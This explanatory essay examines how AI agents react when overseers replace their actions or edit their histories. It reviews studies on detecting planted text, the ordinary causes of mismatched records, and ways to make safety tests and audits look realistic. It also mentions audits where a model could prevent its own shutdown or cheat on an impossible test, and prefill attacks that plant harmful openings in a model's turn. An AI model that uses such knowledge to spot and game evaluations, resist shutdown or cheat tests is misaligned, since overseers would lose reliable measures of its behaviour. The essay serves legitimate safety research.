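In *Update Current State Issue*, a post on an online course's forum, a student describes changing an agent's weather search from Los Angeles to Louisiana before it ran. The history kept the original call. The student reports that the agent said it had received results for Louisiana instead of Los Angeles, then searched for Los Angeles again. The student doesn't mention the agent suspecting an edit. The agent in the course's own demonstration had not remarked on a mismatch.

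These are two users' reports, and they don't show how often agents react in this way. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which the situation changes while an agent is working, provides more systematic evidence that repeated calls have other causes. In a common failure, models kept to their old plan after the change and called the same tools again with similar arguments, without first checking the current state. One agent, for example, kept trying a route that had become blocked. An overseer who sees an agent repeat a replaced action can't tell from the call alone whether the agent is persisting in this way, trying to meet the user's request or reacting to the edit.

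### Whether agents notice missing effects

The closest measurements concern agents whose own actions failed to have the expected effect. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments at which agents tend to act on things that aren't true. They froze each agent's situation just before the decision and had a range of models choose the next action. In one group of cases, the previous action hadn't changed the environment as it should have. For example, an agent sending people messages about their passwords tried to switch from Mike's conversation to Mark's, but Mike's stayed open. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike.

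In this group, the share of cases where a model clearly acted on something false ranged from 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56% for two Llama models. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers built the cases from moments where agents had already gone wrong. The model that scored the answers also agreed with human judges only about 76% of the time. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

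An agent can also see something unexpected and not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. They counted how often agents came across the solution and how often they then opened, ran or otherwise used it.

| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Used it |
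|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | over 90% | at most 6% |

The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B on AppWorld. In 97.5% of its attempts, it read documentation for a command that returned the complete solution to the task, but it ran the command in only 0.5%. More reasoning helped in some settings. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-OSS-120B used 18% of the solutions it found at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to investigate what they found.

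Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and rarely change course in response to anything else. If agents often pass over a file labelled as the answer, they may well pass over a cache folder that should no longer exist. But some agents may have avoided the answer because using it seemed like cheating, and the study's measure can't distinguish this from indifference. The models tested are also weaker than the best current ones.

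Neither experiment measures whether an agent infers that somebody replaced its action. An agent that notices a folder is still there has noticed a missing effect, but it could blame its own command, the tool or another program. To measure the inference, researchers would have to produce the same missing effect in several ways, such as an overseer's edit in some runs and an ordinary failure in others, and check whether the agent's explanations differ. No published study seems to have done this.

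### Ordinary causes of the same clues

For many agents, commands, histories and files change for routine reasons. Such changes are probably much more common than an overseer replacing a suspicious action, so even an agent that notices every discrepancy would usually be wrong to blame an overseer.

People who approve tool calls can often edit them first. Dataiku's *Human approval* describes an option in another company's agent software that lets a user change the inputs of a call awaiting approval. The user might be correcting a date or a recipient, but the change could look the same to the agent as an intervention made for safety reasons.

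Programs can make such changes without a person. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points in a session. A hook can rewrite a tool's input after Claude has produced it and before the tool runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a server reviews Claude's calls, and Claude Code may refuse a call that a hook has changed since the review. Claude can then issue the changed call itself, which leaves an unusual command in the history that Claude did write, although the change came from the hook.

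Hooks can also change the text on the user's screen without changing Claude's history. If the user then quotes the displayed text, it won't match Claude's earlier message. This looks like a rewritten history, although the history is accurate.

Failed connections produce both missing and duplicate effects. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) distinguishes between the response an agent receives and what actually happened on the server. A request can time out after the server has already carried it out. The agent reads an error, tries again and creates a second order or file. If it later finds two, it may have a record of only one success. LangChain warns that tools can also run twice when an application sends several approval decisions at once and one is invalid. The approved tools can run while still appearing to wait for approval, and they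 run again if the application resubmits its decisions.

A saved session can also become out of date. LangChain stores an agent's state in a database so that a person can approve a call minutes, hours or days later. Claude Code can also defer a tool call and keep the session for 30 days by default. Meanwhile, colleagues may edit the files, a scheduled job may empty the cache, or a customer may cancel the order. If someone returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint without restoring the files, the agent will find the results of steps that its history no longer contains. It would find the same thing if an overseer had deleted those steps from the history.

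Other people and programs can also change files while the agent is working. Claude Code has a hook that runs when a chosen file changes on disk, whatever changed it. Claude Code's record of the files that a shell command changed can include a file that another process changed at the same moment. In the cache example, a colleague running the same test could recreate the folder seconds after the agent deleted it.

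Summaries remove evidence of an agent's earlier actions and can leave it with state it can't explain. After Claude Code or Codex condenses a long session, the agent may read that it fixed the price calculation but not which commands it used. If it had deleted a cache folder during that work, it could later find the folder missing and have no record of why.

Claude Code lets a user switch models mid-session, and the new model then continues from a history that another model wrote. The earlier commands appear as the new model's own, but they are all off-policy, with a different style and perhaps different planning habits. If an overseer asks the new model whether it wrote one of them, the correct answer is "no", even though nobody has edited anything.

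## Making replaced actions look natural

Overseers and test designers can remove many of the traces that a replaced action leaves. In the preference experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed nearly all the planted text as its own when that text copied the style of five of its answers. But better wording can't give a command an effect it never had, and a realistic test may still involve a situation that rarely occurs in ordinary use. Disguise also carries a risk, because a model that can't recognise foreign text may be easier to mislead with an invented history. Overseers can instead tell the model that its history may change, but this can make it doubt things it really did.

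### Text written to order

One way to avoid a foreign style is to have the agent's own model write the replacement. Wang and colleagues did this in their main experiment, but the Claude models still disowned some of the replacements. One likely reason is that the instructions changed how the model wrote. The instructions for writing an earlier reply asked for a few sentences with brief reasoning. But when Opus answered a question about phone keyboard clicks normally, its entire reply was "Off." The planted reply took the same side in four sentences and mentioned quiet offices and public transport. Opus accepted that reply as its own, although it would probably not have written it without those instructions.

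A model's internal reaction to its own text can also change if it wrote the text under different instructions from those it reads it under. In one experiment from *From Simulation to Enaction*, Llama-3.1-70B wrote replies in eight roles and then read them in each role. Its predictions had the lowest entropy when the two roles matched. A role such as a pirate changes the writing far more than an instruction to favour one option, so the effect on an ordinary replacement is probably smaller.

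Wang and colleagues then gave each model five of its own unaltered answers to imitate when it wrote the planted text. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for planted answers and from 9% to 0% for earlier replies. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best detector in the main experiment, fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for answers. The five examples were the same for every question, so they could show only the model's general style and format. The Claude models seem to have relied mostly on these two cues to detect planted text.

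The method would be easy to apply to an agent, because its history is full of examples of its own commands. But resistance fell much less than detection. Imitation hid who wrote the planted text without making the model agree with it. The researchers also don't report what happened when Opus could reason before answering, which had greatly improved its detection of ordinary planted text. With time to reason, Opus might still notice differences that it misses when it answers immediately.

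### Paraphrase and borrowed styles

Paraphrasing a message removes its original wording but adds the paraphraser's own habits. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of disguising replacements in the benchmark where models rated how suspicious a message looked. In one, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a replacement it had written. In the other, one model wrote the replacement in the style of another. Several models rated these messages slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements, and the researchers conclude that both methods leave their own traces.

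This is consistent with the success of the five examples. The imitators copied another model's style rather than the style of the conversation the message would join, so there was little reason to expect their messages to fit in better than ordinary replacements. Which of six models wrote a replacement also made little difference. The raters seem to have reacted to a mismatch with the surrounding messages, which imitating an unrelated model would not fix.

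Rewriting can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't affect detection. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased the planted openings of answers, Gemini 3 Flash resisted them 21 percentage points less often, although the arguments were the same. A researcher who paraphrases a history to make it less recognisable may therefore change the test result for reasons unrelated to detection.

Resampling avoids the problem of style, though it can't hide that the model was nearly certain to do something else.

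### Joins and metadata

Some traces come from the way software assembles the text. Opus justified one of its "not me" answers by pointing to missing spaces after punctuation, such as between "doesn't." and "I". About 7% of its explanations for planted answers mentioned damaged text, compared with almost none for reasoning or earlier replies. An editor can prevent such errors by checking where pieces of text meet, or by replacing a whole command instead of part of one.

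Wang and colleagues recommend looking for hidden tags, like the message IDs that gave away some transcripts, in the raw request that reaches the model. They also recommend checking for differences in how the software formats tool calls and stores messages.

This kind of cleaning has few drawbacks. A tag or a missing space reflects how the software works, so removing it makes the history more natural and a recognition test more informative about whether a model knows its own work. But it doesn't change the content of the message.

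### The plan, the files and the request

In the cache example, copying the agent's usual way of typing the command would remove the difference in style, but the deletion would still be missing. To hide that too, the overseer would have to change or remove the agent's plan.

Even then, the overseer controls only the agent's earlier actions, and what the agent does next can reveal the edit. In one case, Opus was given planted reasoning that favoured saltwater over freshwater. It finished the reasoning, answered "Freshwater", and later cited the contradiction as evidence that someone had inserted the reasoning. The contradiction arose only when Opus added its own answer. An agent could create a similar inconsistency by returning to its original plan a few steps after a carefully rewritten action.

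If the deletion has already run, the folder will be gone even if the history looks perfect. Hiding that would require restoring the folder with its old contents or giving the agent false results every time it looks for the folder.

The second option soon becomes difficult because a false directory listing must agree with the next test run, with any program that reads the folder, and with any other check the agent makes. Even if the edit looks natural, the user's request can lead the agent to try the original action again.

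### Realistic surroundings in safety tests

Test designers have worked on a larger version of this problem, since they may have to invent the user, the files and the tool results as well as the history. One solution is to start from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did when they developed their method of simulating a model's release. Three of them had already published work on "production evaluations" in December 2025.

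The 2026 study measured how much its simulations looked like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Other monitors checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers work.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
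| Reasoning mentions a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier seemed to recognise traditional tests mainly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Some of its mistakes on real conversations involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

These results show that real context can make a test look like ordinary use. They show less about histories written by another author, because in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The classifier was also used to detect signs of a test, not signs of a different author.

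Agents are harder to simulate because a new model may run commands that the old one never ran. Letting it run them on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model produce the tool results, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that repeated commands could return the same results
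- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

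This is strong evidence that simulated tool results can be convincing, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers included only sessions for which they had the complete code, and they used GPT-5.4 as both simulator and judge. They also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. Replacing an action could cause such a divergence, since the agent's later steps may depend on something that wasn't in the original session.

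### When the task gives the test away

Many safety tests can't use real conversations because the situations they study are too rare. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model act as an auditor that invents a situation and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. It also revised the auditor's instructions by adding concrete names and places, removing wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious.

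With both changes, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. The developers mainly tried to reduce explicit statements about being tested and had no firm evidence on how much unspoken awareness fell.

More subtle scenarios also made the results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer unrequested actions, but in the transcripts some appeared to have missed the opportunity to misbehave or ignored it. A lower rate of misconduct could therefore just mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

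The realism filter is off by default in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which runs these audits in Inspect. When a researcher turns it on, it requires a realism score of at least 0.6. The UK AI Security Institute has built an extension of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

Using real deployment materials also makes audits look more natural. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their scenarios asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests, although one test was impossible to pass. A judge compared each audit with transcripts of real use and tried to identify the audit. It chose wrong 4.6% of the time when the auditor lacked the real materials and 32.8% of the time when the auditor had them.

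That figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 49.5%. OpenAI's judge chose between two endings to one session, while this judge compared entire transcripts about different tasks, which gave it many more possible clues.

Kissane and colleagues also tried a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent the shutdown. Using real materials alone left the audits' success rate near zero. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%. The event itself was the main clue. Anthropic distinguishes clues like this, which come from the task, from avoidable ones in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results. A planted misdeed is also a clue that comes from the task, and a test of whether the model will continue the misdeed has to include it.

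Real situations can look like tests for the same reason. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests, and it judged real conversations with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary ones. So a model that suspects a test because of something shocking in its history may be reacting only to the content.

For one scenario, the researchers also ran ten audits of Sonnet 4.5 and ten of DeepSeek V3.2, then had both models judge all twenty transcripts. Neither model was notably better or worse at spotting tests in its own transcripts than in the other's. A style unlike the model's own may therefore reveal that someone else wrote a history without making that history look more like a test, though twenty audits can't rule out a modest effect.

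Making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated to make the impossible test pass. This is mildly reassuring about less realistic tests of this behaviour. But the improved audits were still recognisable in two thirds of comparisons, so the model might behave differently if it were convinced the situation was real.

### Checks on altered histories

Developers can also prevent changes or make them detectable by software. A technical check can establish whether text has changed, whereas a model can only guess from the style. Anthropic has such a check on its newest models, but the result goes to the software that sent the request, not to the model, so the check doesn't by itself help the model recognise a change.

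Limits on prefill have a similar effect on unfinished messages. Wang and colleagues tested whether 75 combinations of models and providers would continue an unfinished sentence in the model's own turn. They kept only the 23 that completed all three test sentences without starting over or repeating the opening.

These protections make it harder for outsiders both to mislead a model and to study recognition. The Claude models in the preference experiment came from the last generation that accepts unfinished messages, so outside researchers can't repeat the reasoning and answer conditions on newer ones. A developer presumably has more freedom with its own models, so it may be the only one able to run some of these tests.

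### Recognition as protection

One known attack on models is to plant text in the model's turns, either the beginning of a harmful answer or an earlier message agreeing to help. The model may then continue as if it had chosen to help. A model that recognises that it didn't write this text has a good reason not to treat it as a commitment.

But a model can also resist replaced actions without recognising that they were replaced, as Opus did on serious subjects. So even if a test designer disguises planted misdeeds well, the model may still object to them.

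An agent's ability to recognise invented text matters more when the text is harmless in itself. Suppose someone inserts a message in which the agent says it has checked a customer's identity. The agent would have no moral objection to the message and would probably go on to change the account. To avoid this, it would have to recognise that it never wrote the message or notice that no tool result supports it. Training a model to ignore who wrote its history would make safety tests easier to run but could leave it more exposed to this kind of fraud.

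Tests with planted misdeeds still have some value even if models can sometimes recognize them. Wang and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could pass these tests consistently only if it reliably told planted misdeeds from its own and objected only to the planted ones. That would be hard, because models' answers about authorship often depend on how the question is worded. Partial recognition could still make a model look safer than it is, by adding some objections that would not occur in real use. The researchers therefore recommend that developers measure recognition in their leading models and report detection and resistance separately.

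### Telling the model

A developer could tell the model about changes instead of disguising them. The general warning tested by Wang and colleagues raised detection and resistance, but it also made Opus depart from its own genuine earlier reply in 12% of conversations, up from 1%. This happened even though the warning included instructions for Opus to continue as normal if the content sounded like its own, and not to second-guess itself on every turn.

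If 10 of 1,000 conversations contained a replaced reply, a warned model with these rates would reverse itself in about 119 of the 990 unaltered ones, compared with about 10 without the warning. When replacements are this rare, the warning would cause over a hundred unnecessary reversals to help with at most ten replacements. The questions were about matters of taste, so changing an answer did no harm, but an agent that doubts its record of having paid an invoice might pay it again.

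A notice attached to a particular change avoids much of this. LangChain's default note about a replaced call, for example, gives the agent no reason to doubt the rest of its history. Such a notice should also prevent some false explanations, because an agent that knows a reviewer chose the command doesn't have to invent a reason for choosing it. Wang and colleagues tested only the general warning, so their false-alarm figure doesn't apply to notices about particular changes.

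There is little to gain from hiding ordinary corrections by a user or reviewer. A safety test that plants a history has good reason to hide the change, because a notice would remove the belief that the test depends on. The choice is less clear when an overseer replaces suspicious actions. A notice could spare an honest agent from puzzling over a missing effect, but an overseer who doubts the agent's intentions may not want to reveal which actions it replaced. However, an uninformed agent may retry the original action without knowing that somebody objected to it.
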